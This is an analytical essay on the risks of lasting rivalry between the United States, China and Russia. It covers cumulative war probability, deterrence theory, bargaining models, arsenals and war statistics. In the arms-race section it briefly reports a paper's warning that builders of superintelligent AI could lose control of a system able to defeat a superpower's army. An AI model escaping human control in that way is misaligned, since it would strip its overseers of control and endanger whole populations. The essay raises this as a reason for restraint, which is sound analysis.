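# Permanent Great-Power Rivalry in a World of Nuclear, Biological and Autonomous Weapons

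## The argument that permanent rivalry is too dangerous

A great power is a state with the military and economic strength to act anywhere in the world. Today that mainly means the United States, China and Russia, though lists vary. *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, a 2018 conference talk by Brian Tse, counts all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which adds Britain and France. Two great powers are rivals when, over a long period, each treats the other as a military threat and plans for war with it. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for more than four decades without going to war with each other.

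Rivals with nuclear weapons rely on deterrence, in which each tries to prevent an attack by threatening retaliation that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. The threat is believable only if a state could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, an ability called second-strike capability. When both sides have it, neither can disarm the other by striking first. Defenders of armed rivalry credit this arrangement with preventing a third world war. Since the 1950s, some scientists and philosophers have argued that great powers cannot rely on it forever, and that remaining rivals indefinitely is too dangerous.

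### The premises

Different writers stress different parts of the argument. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. Rivalry carries a chance of war that recurs every year.
2. A war between great powers could involve weapons able to kill on a global scale.
3. Rivalry does harm even in peacetime, by driving secret weapons programmes and blocking cooperation.
4. The danger grows with time, since even a small annual risk adds up over decades.
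5. Less dangerous relationships between great powers are possible.

The argument does not need the claim about peacetime harm, but it does need the claim that something safer is possible, because governments have to live with a danger that has no alternative. The alternative has to be safer than deterrence once it exists, and the rivals have to be able to reach it without making war more likely in the process. This applies both to a modest settlement and to a full programme for ending the rivalry, such as the one the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon put forward in 2025.

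Critics mostly dispute the claims that war remains a threat, that the risk accumulates over time, and that better relationships are possible. John Mueller, an American political scientist, thinks war between states may be disappearing. He attributes this to a change in attitudes toward war that took hold in Europe after two world wars and has since spread. If he is right, the annual chance of a great-power war may be falling, and if it falls fast enough, the cumulative risk could stay small. *Great power conflict*, Stephen Clare's profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists other reasons why the risk may have dropped since 1945: nuclear deterrence, the spread of democracy, the growth of trade, and international institutions. Clare finds these somewhat encouraging but thinks the peace has not yet lasted long enough to show whether the risk has fallen.

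Offensive realism holds that great powers always seek dominance in their own region and superiority in nuclear weapons, and that, in Tse's summary, conflict among them will never end. An offensive realist can therefore accept everything the argument says about the danger of war and still reject its conclusion, on the grounds that no safer relationship would last. This objection is hard to combine with Mueller's, because someone who thinks war is dying out has little reason to think that great powers cannot achieve peaceful relations.

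The claim that rivalry does harm in peacetime has the firmest support, because much of that harm has already happened. Clare's profile for 80,000 Hours notes that the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but continued developing biological weapons for decades, and that accidental releases from its facilities killed dozens of people. In 2022 China pulled out of climate talks with the United States in protest at American conduct over Taiwan, and the Russian delegation reportedly held up efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), adds that China later broke off arms-control talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Rivalry also leads governments to fund some useful things, such as vaccines and early-warning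 sensors, so its net effect is less certain than these harms alone suggest.

### Three meanings of "unaffordable"

People who call rivalry unaffordable may have quite different costs in mind, and evidence about one of them can be worthless for another.

One measure of the danger is expected deaths, the number of people a war would kill multiplied by the chance that it happens. By Clare's figure, World War II killed about 66 million people, so a one per cent chance of another war that size amounts to 660,000 expected deaths. A great-power war could reach that scale without nuclear winter or an engineered plague. Clare puts the chance of some kind of great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, but thinks it would probably be far smaller than World War II. Most of the expected deaths come from the less likely wars that escalate.

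Another risk is extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Estimates of this risk are much lower and much less certain. Clare's best guess is that war has between a 0.05% and a 2% chance of directly causing such a catastrophe in the next century. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Precipice Revisited* that he did not rate the nuclear risk higher because there was no known scientific pathway from a war with existing arsenals to human extinction. A reader can accept that and still think the expected deaths intolerable, while for people who give great weight to future generations, even the low end of Clare's range matters a lot.

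The third cost is money and lost cooperation. Financially, the great powers can afford their rivalry. World military spending came to 2.5% of global economic output in 2025, according to SIPRI (2026). China spent an estimated 1.7% of its output, equal to its average over the previous nine years. Russia, which is fighting a war in Ukraine, is under more strain. Its military took 7.5% of output and 20% of all government spending, the highest share of the budget SIPRI has ever recorded there. Not all of this spending is due to great-power rivalry, since states without a great-power rival also keep armies. Lost cooperation may well do more harm than the spending, but nobody can reliably estimate what a climate agreement or an inspection system that never came about would have been worth.

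### From the Manifesto to the risk factor

In London in July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat presented the press with a response to the hydrogen bomb signed by eleven people, including Albert Einstein, who had died that April. *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) warned that a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima could now be built, and that its radioactive dust could spread much further than people had supposed. A war with many such bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". The manifesto presented this as a possibility that nobody could rule out, and added that the experts who knew most were the gloomiest.

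The signatories then argued that prohibiting the bombs without abolishing war would not be enough. Once a war had started, they reasoned, both sides would go back to making hydrogen bombs whatever they had promised in peacetime, because a side that made them would defeat a side that did not. States would therefore have to give up war itself, which would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". Agreements to renounce nuclear weapons were still worth having as a first step, since they would lower tension and ease the fear of a surprise attack. Some of the eleven signatories had reservations. The physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie wanted the limits on sovereignty to be "agreed by all and in the interests of all", and the geneticist Hermann Muller insisted on a balanced reduction of all armaments.

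The appeal opposed war but left room for a kind of rivalry. The signatories expected East and West to go on disagreeing and asked only that they not settle the disagreement by fighting. They also presented a choice between renouncing war and ending the human race, but in the 71 years since, governments have done neither. That supports the defenders of deterrence, though it is also what one would expect if the annual risk were real but small. *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, Pugwash's own account, describes how the appeal led to a conference of scientists at Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957, and from there to a permanent organisation.

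More recent writers have framed the argument in terms of existential risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defined an existential risk as anything that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, including extinction and a collapse without recovery. He distinguished this from an existential risk factor. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, restate his definition of a risk factor as a situation or event that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more probable or leaves people less able to respond to one. Great-power war is the usual example. Such a war might leave most of humanity alive but still push governments to use weapons of mass destruction or fund worse ones.

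Two years before Ord's book, Tse had explained the same idea with a comparison to smoking. Smoking leads to many diseases, so a tobacco tax that reduces smoking prevents deaths from all of them. Tse argued that conflict between great powers can likewise lead to many catastrophes. Some are direct, such as famine after a nuclear war. Others happen because a state takes risks to get a new technology before its enemy does. Tse cited India, which developed a nuclear weapons programme after its 1962 war with China.

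The comparison with smoking is helpful, but it makes the evidence about rivalry look stronger than it is. Researchers established the effects of tobacco by comparing very large numbers of smokers with non-smokers. There is only one history of nuclear rivalry, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the rivalry. A second difference is central to the dispute. Defenders of deterrence claim that armed rivalry protects the rivals from war, whereas nobody claims that smoking protects smokers from lung cancer.

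In Clare's version the risk factor is international tension, which can do damage before any war begins. He asks readers to imagine a device that measures tension as a thermometer measures heat, and to consider how much more they would worry about the coming decades if the reading were high. He then describes three pathways from rivalry to lasting harm:

- **Tension makes other dangers worse.** Rivals race to build new weapons, neglect safety in order to develop technology faster (Clare's main current worry is artificial intelligence), and stop working together on shared problems.
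- **War causes an existential catastrophe directly.** Clare thinks this extremely unlikely, but he does not think anyone can dismiss it.
- **War changes who runs the world.** A conflict on the scale of World War II could reshape international institutions and the balance of power just as dangerous new technologies arrive, with effects that long outlast the fighting.

The Cold War offers plenty of evidence about the effects of tension. No war has ended civilisation, so the argument that one could has to rely on physical models and extrapolation. It is hard to think of an observation that would show, early enough to be useful, whether a war could set humanity on a worse course for centuries.

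Critics have objected less to the concept of a risk factor than to the numbers attached to it. *A Critique of The Precipice*, written by four participants in a critical-review exercise, praises Ord for including risk factors but doubts his probability estimates. It finds no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, and points out that nobody gets feedback on predictions of unprecedented events. It also finds no agreed way to weigh a risk factor against a danger that is more probable in itself, so people can choose whichever framework suits what they already believe. The same objection applies to rivalry, because calling it a risk factor means that it raises the overall risk but doesn't establish by how much.

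In *The Precipice*, Ord wrote that a great-power war within the decade seemed "almost unthinkable". After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he concluded that nuclear risk had risen because of the war, the prospect of a new arms race and a collapse in private funding for work on arms reduction.

### Three classes of weapon

The argument covers nuclear, biological and autonomous weapons together, but they differ in cost, speed, how easily outsiders can see them and how they spread.

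Nuclear weapons are expensive. SIPRI reports that in 2025 the United States allocated $9.9 billion to a single programme for new missile submarines. Nuclear arsenals are also fairly visible, although governments are becoming more secretive and submarines at sea remain hidden. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates each country's arsenal partly from its observable forces and partly from how much plutonium and enriched uranium it has probably produced. Nuclear weapons are also fast, and leaders under attack would have minutes to decide how to respond. The US Department of Defense believes that China's satellites can detect a missile launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. A warhead does not reproduce, but fallout and soot from burning cities can carry the harm far beyond the target.

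A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism or a toxin prepared for hostile use. It can cost far less than a nuclear arsenal and is much easier to hide, because the same equipment and skills serve ordinary medicine. Victims may feel nothing for days. Unlike the other weapons in the argument, a contagious agent multiplies after release and may spread back to the country that used it. Ord worries that as biotechnology gets easier, more people will be able to make such a weapon, which raises the chance that one of them will want to. Biological weapons are also a problem for the theory that armed rivalry keeps the peace. International law bans them, so states that have them keep them secret, and a weapon can't deter rivals who don't know it exists.

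An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Drones that a human pilot steers throughout do not qualify, though they can look identical from outside because the difference is in the software. Autonomous weapons can be cheap and quick to build in large numbers, they can react faster than a person, and their software can be copied. The claim about killing on a global scale is weakest for these weapons. They would most plausibly do so indirectly, by helping to start a nuclear war. Wan describes how a Ukrainian drone attack in June 2025 damaged more than 40 Russian strategic bombers, part of Russia's nuclear forces, and warns that Moscow could have taken it for a deliberate Western attempt to weaken its deterrent.

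### Arsenals and spending in 2026

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's warhead estimates for January 2026 and SIPRI's spending figures for 2025. The total includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The stockpile is what the armed forces could use, and deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| | Total warheads | Stockpile | Deployed | Military spending | Share of GDP |
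|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 4,400 | 1,796 | $190 billion (estimate) | 7.5% |
| United States | 5,042 | 3,700 | 1,770 | $954 billion | 3.1% |
| China | 620 | 620 | 34 | $336 billion (estimate) | 1.7% |
| World | 12,187 | 9,745 | 4,012 | $2,887 billion | 2.5% |

The total is far below its 1986 peak of approximately 70,300 warheads (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, 2025, since updated). Most of the decline came in the 1990s. It continues now only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired, while the number of usable warheads rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, nearly all of them Russian or American, are on ballistic missiles at high alert.

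China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, but SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) points out that if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will still have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States has in its stockpile now. China is also putting some warheads on missiles and building an early-warning system, which Kristensen and Korda think is meant to strengthen its second-strike capability. No treaty has limited the two largest arsenals since New START expired in February 2026.

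The three great powers together spent $1,480 billion on their militaries in 2025, or 51% of the world total, according to SIPRI (2026). Comparisons between them are rough because the figures use market exchange rates, and a dollar buys more in China or Russia than in the United States. American spending fell by 7.5% that year, mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine. The drop will probably be brief. StratPost's *Global Military Spending Rises in 2025* quotes SIPRI's Nan Tian as saying that Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026 and that the figure could reach $1.5 trillion in 2027.

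## Theory of how risk accumulates and why rivals accept it

A small annual risk becomes a large cumulative one over decades. Governments can check this arithmetic, yet great powers have kept up their rivalries. Political scientists explain this in several ways, and some think the rivals are right to do so.

### Adding up an annual risk

Suppose the chance of a nuclear war in any one year is p. The chance of getting through that year without one is then 1 − p. If the risk is the same the next year, the chance of getting through both is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one war during those n years is the remainder:

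1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1% a year, the chance of war is about 39% over 50 years and 63% over a century. If p is 0.2%, it is about 10% and 18%. As long as p stays the same, war becomes practically certain if the rivalry lasts long enough. A lower p only delays it, since the chance of war reaches 50% after about 69 years at 1% and about 346 years at 0.2%.

If the annual risk instead starts at 1% and halves every decade, the total risk over all time is only about 18%. With a faster decline, the total is lower still. In The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), the political scientist Joseph Nye quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk is 1% this year and falls by a fifth each year, the total is 5%.

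| Annual risk of war | Over 50 years | Over 100 years | For all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 39% | 63% | certain |
| 0.2%, constant | 10% | 18% | certain |
| 1%, halving after every decade | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 1%, falling by a fifth every year | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The world has some chance of never having a nuclear war only if the annual risks of all future years add up to a finite total. Even if the risk drops to 0.1% a year and stays there, war is still certain eventually, though the cumulative probability would take almost 700 years to reach 50%. The timing of reductions also matters, because in the example where the risk halves every decade, more than half of the 18% total risk comes from the first ten years, before the first reduction.

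The best-known version of the argument comes from Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer and co-inventor of public-key cryptography. *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985) divides history into two states, armed defence and global war. The world entered global war in 1914 and 1939 and returned from it both times. Hellman argued that there might be no return from a nuclear war, so planners should treat it as an absorbing state, one that a system can enter but never leave. He compared deterrence to Russian roulette, in which adding chambers to the revolver only delays the player's death. He concluded that a third world war was "a mathematical certainty" on the current path.

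Hellman added that it made no difference whether the probability varied over time. Garwin's example shows that this is wrong, because the risk in it is above zero every year but the total never passes 5%. The mistake also undermines Hellman's conclusion that only a "world beyond war", in which the risk is zero, could save civilisation. A risk that keeps falling fast enough would also do, and rivals could achieve that without first abolishing war.

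Hellman later tried to estimate p. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), a news report on his work, describes how he considered only crises involving Cuba and broke the path to nuclear use into steps. He estimated that events capable of starting such a crisis occur at a rate of 6% a year, that a third of them lead to a major crisis, and that 10% to 50% of major crises lead to the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplying these gives a 0.2% to 1% chance of nuclear use each year. For a full-scale nuclear war arising from such a crisis, he estimated 0.02% to 0.5% a year.

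Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, used a simpler method to estimate the annual risk of nuclear war. He rejected 10% because the world would then have had less than one chance in 500 of getting through 60 years without a nuclear war. He rejected 0.1% because it would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before one happened. That left roughly 1%, with a range from 0.3% to 3%. His case against 10% is much stronger than his case against 0.1%. Sixty years without nuclear war would have a 55% chance at 1% a year and a 94% chance at 0.1%, so the record gives no reason to prefer 1%. To reject 0.1%, Hellman relies on judgement, including an informal poll of about 1,000 people, most of whom thought it too low. He also points out that even 0.1% a year means almost a 10% chance over a century, which he considers unacceptable.

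### Several weapons and a common cause

The same multiplication can be used to combine different dangers within a single year. Suppose, for illustration, that the annual chance of a nuclear war is 0.5%, of a major biological attack 0.2%, and of a catastrophe that begins with autonomous weapons 0.1%. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.995 × 0.998 × 0.999), or just under 0.8%. Adding the three gives almost the same result because the risks are so small. A treaty that removed the biological danger would leave about three quarters of the total risk.

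If rivalry causes all three, however, they will tend to happen together. Imagine that one year in ten is tense, that each danger has a 5% chance of occurring in a tense year, and that none can occur in a calm one. The chance of each danger then averages 0.5% a year. The chance of at least one in a given year is about the same as if the dangers were independent (1.4% instead of 1.5%), but the chance of two or more is about ten times as high. A country fighting an epidemic during a nuclear war would have far less capacity to recover from either.

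Tse's point about the tobacco tax applies here, because halving the number of tense years would halve all three risks. Banning one of the weapons would remove about a third of the total risk, and might lead the rivals to invest more in the other two.

Hellman's essay *Nuclear War*, from the late 1980s, lists many small ways in which a nuclear war could start, including computer faults, local conflicts, drunken guards and stolen plutonium. It traces them all to a "mentality of war". That is hard to accept for some of them, since a terrorist who steals plutonium does not need two great powers to be enemies. *What Are the Odds* (2013), an article that combines three routes to nuclear war, names several more that it leaves out, including a deranged leader and an unauthorised launch. Ending a rivalry would reduce the number of weapons ready to fire and probably make these events less dangerous,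 but they could still happen.

### Objections to the calculation

Nye objects to comparing the risk of nuclear war to a game of chance, because leaders can learn from a frightening crisis, while one coin toss has no effect on the next. In his view, nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it more likely in 1962.

The formula can allow for changing risk if each year's p is the chance of war given everything that has happened so far, including the lessons of earlier crises. The chances of survival still multiply. Nye's example shows that p can fall after a scare, but it can also rise. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the risk before the war in Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. He accepts that the risk has varied greatly but uses a constant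 rate for the future, arguing that nobody can tell when the next dangerous period will come. This works if dangerous periods keep recurring at about the same rate, which optimists deny.

When p is uncertain, putting a single average estimate into the formula overstates the long-run risk, and the overstatement grows with the uncertainty. Someone who thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero has an average estimate of 1%. For that person, the chance of war over a century is 43%, and it never rises above 50% over any period, because there is a 50% chance that the annual risk is zero.

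Even a correct estimate of the total risk would not settle what to do, because the alternatives and the transition to them carry risks too. Nye warns that unilateral steps towards disarmament could embolden aggressors. Hellman has asked how anyone can reject alternatives as too risky without knowing how risky the present policy is. His question is fair, but nobody knows how risky the alternatives are either.

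Suppose, for illustration, that continuing a rivalry carries a 1% risk of war every year. A settlement would raise the annual risk to 2% for ten years, while the rivals dismantled weapons and tested each other's honesty, and then lower it permanently to 0.2%. Over a century, the settlement would cut the chance of war from 63% to 32%. Over the first decade, however, it would raise the chance from 10% to 18%, and the cumulative chance would stay higher than under continued rivalry for about 23 years, longer than most elected leaders hold office. A leader who cared only about his or her own time in power would refuse the settlement, and so would anyone who doubted that the risk would fall after the ten years.

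### The security dilemma

Short terms of office cannot be the whole explanation, since kings and dictators have kept up rivalries for decades. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave a more general explanation in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so both arm. Jervis contrasted this with life inside a country, where people can put bars on their windows without making their neighbours less safe. Britain needed a large navy before the First World War to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, considered Britain's fleet harmless because no naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin, but he saw Germany's new fleet as a threat of conquest.

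Fear can also narrow the choices that officials consider. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered the cases in which only Britain built one, only Russia did, and both did. If both built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum favoured building and did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

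A government may also arm even when it is sure its rival is peaceful today, because nobody can bind that rival's future leaders. Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when offensive and defensive weapons looked alike. He argued that nuclear weapons ease it. No state can defend itself against a large nuclear attack, but two states can both have second-strike capability, and neither needs to match every weapon the other builds. In the 1970s the United States spent less than 1% of its national output on deterring a direct attack.

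Jervis gave a reason why nuclear-armed rivals don't relax, even though this reasoning implies they should be able to. Great powers want to protect allies and interests far from home, and they depend on a reputation for being willing to run terrible risks to do so. A government may therefore buy weapons it has no military need for because it fears looking weak if it doesn't respond to a rival's build-up.

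### Why bargaining can fail

The security dilemma explains why states arm, but the political scientist James Fearon argued that it does not explain why they fight. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the war eventually produces. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) asks why states fail to reach such agreements.

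He imagined two states dividing $100. They can also fight, at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance that either wins the whole sum. War is therefore worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each of them. Both prefer any deal that gives each more than $30, so either state's share can be anything between $30 and $70. In general, if state A would win with probability w, and war would cost A and B fractions a and b of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between w − a and w + b. The costs of war create this range, and higher costs make it wider.

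The range can disappear if the two sides have different information. If each is certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can give both of them $80. With these costs, the range disappears once each side puts its own chance of winning above 70%.

States could correct such errors by talking honestly, but a state that wants a good deal has a reason to exaggerate its strength or willingness to fight. Russia warned Germany in July 1914 that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German government had expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and did not take the warnings seriously. Before the 1904 war with Japan, Russian leaders were confident of winning, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russian error, because Russia would have had no reason to believe a boast, and a detailed explanation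 would have given away Japan's plan of attack. Sometimes a state can only show that it means to fight by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its army. Fearon noted that such signals may make war more likely.

States that agree on all the facts can still face a commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength against a rival. Suppose A and B divide $100 a year for three years, a war again costs each $20, and the winner takes everything from then on. The odds are even this year, but from next year A will have a 90% chance of winning.

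- If B fights now, it can expect $130, which is half of $300 less the cost of war.
- If B waits, the most A can offer this year is the whole $100. After that, fighting is worth nothing to B (a tenth of $200, less $20), so A has no reason to give it anything.
- An even split every year would be worth $150 to each. A would gladly promise it, but next year A will have every incentive to break the promise.

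So B attacks, even though both states know of a deal they would prefer to war. In Fearon's words, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept", whether or not it expects an invasion. Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts of power underlie several kinds of commitment problem. This matters for any great power that expects a rival's economy or technology to overtake its own.

A big enough advantage from striking first has a similar effect. If each state would win 75% of the time by attacking first, then attacking is worth $55 to each, and no split of $100 can give both that much. Fearon doubted that this had ever caused a war by itself. Even in 1914, when European leaders believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, concern about it came late in the crisis. He thought it more likely to make other disputes harder to settle. Second-strike capability removes most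 of the temptation to attack first, and a technology that threatened second-strike forces would bring it back.

Fearon's theory also applies to peacetime rivalry. The range of acceptable deals moves with each side's chance of winning a war, so a state with a stronger army gets a better deal even if it never fights. Two states that both prefer peace therefore have a reason to keep arming.

### Two models of an arms race

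Whether rivals can stop racing depends partly on what each would gain by racing alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had held back. In a trust dilemma, which Jervis called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it fears being left behind.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies the distinction to artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Advocates of an American race to build it assume that the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage. The paper accepts this assumption and argues that it makes racing extremely dangerous. China or Russia might attack the project before it was finished, and some proposals would use the threat of sabotage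 as a deterrent. The builders might lose control of a system that could, by assumption, defeat a superpower's army. If they kept control, the few people in charge could use it against their own country's democracy. The paper concludes that winning is worth little, which makes the race a trust dilemma.

The first table uses their payoffs, with A's listed first in each pair. Their printed version appears to swap the two uneven outcomes, so the numbers here come from their written definition.

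| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. Both restraint and racing are therefore stable, and both sides prefer restraint. Raising the value of racing alone from 2 to 12 turns this into a prisoner's dilemma:

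| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does better by racing whether or not B races, and the same is true for B, so both race and end up with 1 each. People who want to race and people who want a treaty disagree mainly about whether that number is closer to 2 or to 12.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that inspections would not have to be perfect. With their payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than one chance in nine that B will too. But this threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to hold back alone. If that outcome is worth −50 to A, it needs to be about 86% sure that B will hold back. A state might well value the outcome that low if it believes its rival would gain complete military dominance. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drove the security dilemma most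 strongly, and that a state's ability to survive being cheated was one of the best foundations for cooperation.

Fearon thought that if two states faced a pure trust dilemma, they should be able to solve it by talking. Long arms races suggest that the rivals also have conflicting aims, or that they can't verify each other's promises. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, repeated play can make cooperation worthwhile because each side can punish cheating in the next round, but only if the side that was cheated survives to do so.

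### The case for deterrence

Defenders of deterrence think rivals accept the risk because they have good reason to believe it is very small. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, went further than most, arguing in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries might make the world safer.

Waltz starts from how easily people misjudge conventional wars. In 1853 and 1854, Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War expecting an easy victory. In 1941, Japan attacked the United States hoping the Americans would tire and accept a compromise. Leaders could take such gambles because defeat would be distant and limited. With nuclear weapons, a leader can foresee disaster without carefully estimating the enemy's forces, and misjudging whether two cities or ten would be lost does not change the decision. Waltz therefore saw no reason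 for states to fight if they "can't win much and might lose everything."

He also thought deterrence removed motives for war. A state that can retaliate does not need to conquer a buffer zone to be safe. A country defending its own land usually cares more about it than the attacker does, and the attacker knows this. New weapons also upset the balance less than they used to. Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906 because battleships had to fight each other. A newer missile does not make an older one obsolete in this way, because the older one only has to survive an attack and reach its target. In Fearon's terms, nuclear weapons make war so destructive that almost any deal is better than fighting.

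The historian John Lewis Gaddis named the decades after 1945 "the long peace" in a 1986 essay. He attributed it partly to nuclear weapons, and also to the simplicity of a world with two superpowers, their limited dependence on each other, and satellites that let each watch the other's forces. He also thought the two had worked out unwritten rules, such as respecting each other's spheres of influence and not attacking each other directly. On this account, a rivalry can become safer with practice, so p can fall over time, as it must if the total risk is to stay limited. It takes statistical analysis to judge whether the peace since 1945 has lasted long enough to support such claims.

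Waltz also attributed much of the peace to there being only two great powers. He argued that when there are several, states find it harder to tell who threatens whom and easier to misjudge alliances. There are now three, the United States, Russia and China, so half of his explanation no longer applies as it did. His theory also requires every nuclear state to keep its forces under control. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in a book on the subject, doubted that military organisations were reliable enough to do this. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) called the debate unfair because Sagan needed to be right only once, while Waltz had to be right every time.

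That remark repeats the accumulation argument, which Waltz (1990) answered in *Nuclear myths and political realities*. He rejected the belief that a breakdown of deterrence would mean Armageddon, because he expected leaders who had used a few weapons to stop. If he is right, the chance of some nuclear use may accumulate much faster than the chance of a catastrophe. No two nuclear powers have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, so this is untested. *Beyond Waltz's Nuclear World*, a later reply, disagrees with him about the long run, arguing that fear cannot be a permanent basis for order and that nuclear-armed states will have to build trust.

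### Schelling's brink

A threat to start a nuclear war deliberately over a distant ally is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state can instead make a "threat that leaves something to chance". It mobilises troops or moves ships into the path of the other side's, creating a situation that might get out of hand, and relies on the fear of that to make the other side back down. Schelling compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper towards the edge. Two people roped together on it can't be sure exactly where they would start to fall.

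Even a small risk of nuclear war can be enough to make a state back down. If war would be 100 times as bad for the state as giving way, it should give way once the chance of war passes 1%. A rival that cares more about the dispute can win by tolerating slightly more risk. Most such contests end without war, but the threat works only if the danger is real. Over twenty crises with a 1% risk each, the chance of at least one war is about 18%.

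This undermines the most reassuring version of deterrence, in which the weapons are so terrible that the risk of war disappears. Nye calls the problem a usability paradox, because weapons deter only if they could be used, but making them too usable invites disaster. Fearon's bargaining model leads to the same difficulty. If war would cost each state $200 instead of $20, each would prefer any split of the $100 to fighting, even one that gave it nothing. The cost of war then no longer limits how much either can demand, so they compete over who is more willing to take risks.

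Schelling's point matters most for allies and disputed areas, where resolve is in doubt, and less for an attack on a nuclear power's own territory, since few leaders would gamble on that power failing to retaliate. Jervis thought this problem was less serious than the dangers of the pre-nuclear world, because rivals can usually both stand firm on what each cares about most. The difficult cases are places that both care about, and rivals with fewer of them have fewer occasions for brinkmanship.

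In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder identified a related problem, now known as the stability–instability paradox. If both sides are sure that neither will start an all-out nuclear war, each may feel safer starting a smaller one. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought at Kargil, in Kashmir, the following year. Waltz could reply that the fighting stayed limited, as he would have predicted. Schelling's reasoning suggests that it stayed limited partly because both governments feared it might escalate, and that some of that fear was justified.

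## What war statistics show about great powers and rivals

Waltz and Gaddis cited the decades after 1945 as a sign that nuclear-armed rivals can keep the peace. Those decades are good evidence only if great powers used to fight often enough to make such a long gap between wars surprising.

### How often great powers fight

Most statistical work on war uses the Correlates of War database, begun at the University of Michigan in the 1960s. It lists wars since 1816 that killed at least 1,000 people in battle. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analysed the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. On average, a new one broke out every 1.9 years, and 79% ended within two years.

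Battle deaths are easier to estimate than civilian deaths, but they can be a small part of a war's total. The database lists about 17 million battle deaths for World War II, roughly a quarter of the people the war killed. The gap is far wider for the Taiping rebellion, a civil war in nineteenth-century China that killed 20 million people by commonly cited estimates. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) note in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* that the database lists about 111,000 battle deaths for the rebellion and covers only its later phase.

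Wars between great powers are much rarer than wars in general. In a profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare counts about two a century over the past 500 years, or a 2% chance each year. At that rate, the world had a 20% chance of getting through the 80 years after World War II without one. If the risk were 0.5% a year, the chance would have been 67%, a little over three times as high. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now be about 77% confident in the lower one. The peace would have to last 148 years, until 2093, before its probability at 2% a year fell below 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

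The answer depends heavily on how a great-power war is defined. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that almost every kind of violence has declined over the centuries. Using 1495 to 1945 as his baseline, he calculated a one-in-a-thousand chance that the next 65 years would contain only one great-power war. He counted the Korean War, in which Chinese and American troops fought each other, as that war. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen quotes the calculation in a comment on *I'm interviewing Bear Braumoeller about 'Only The Dead'*.

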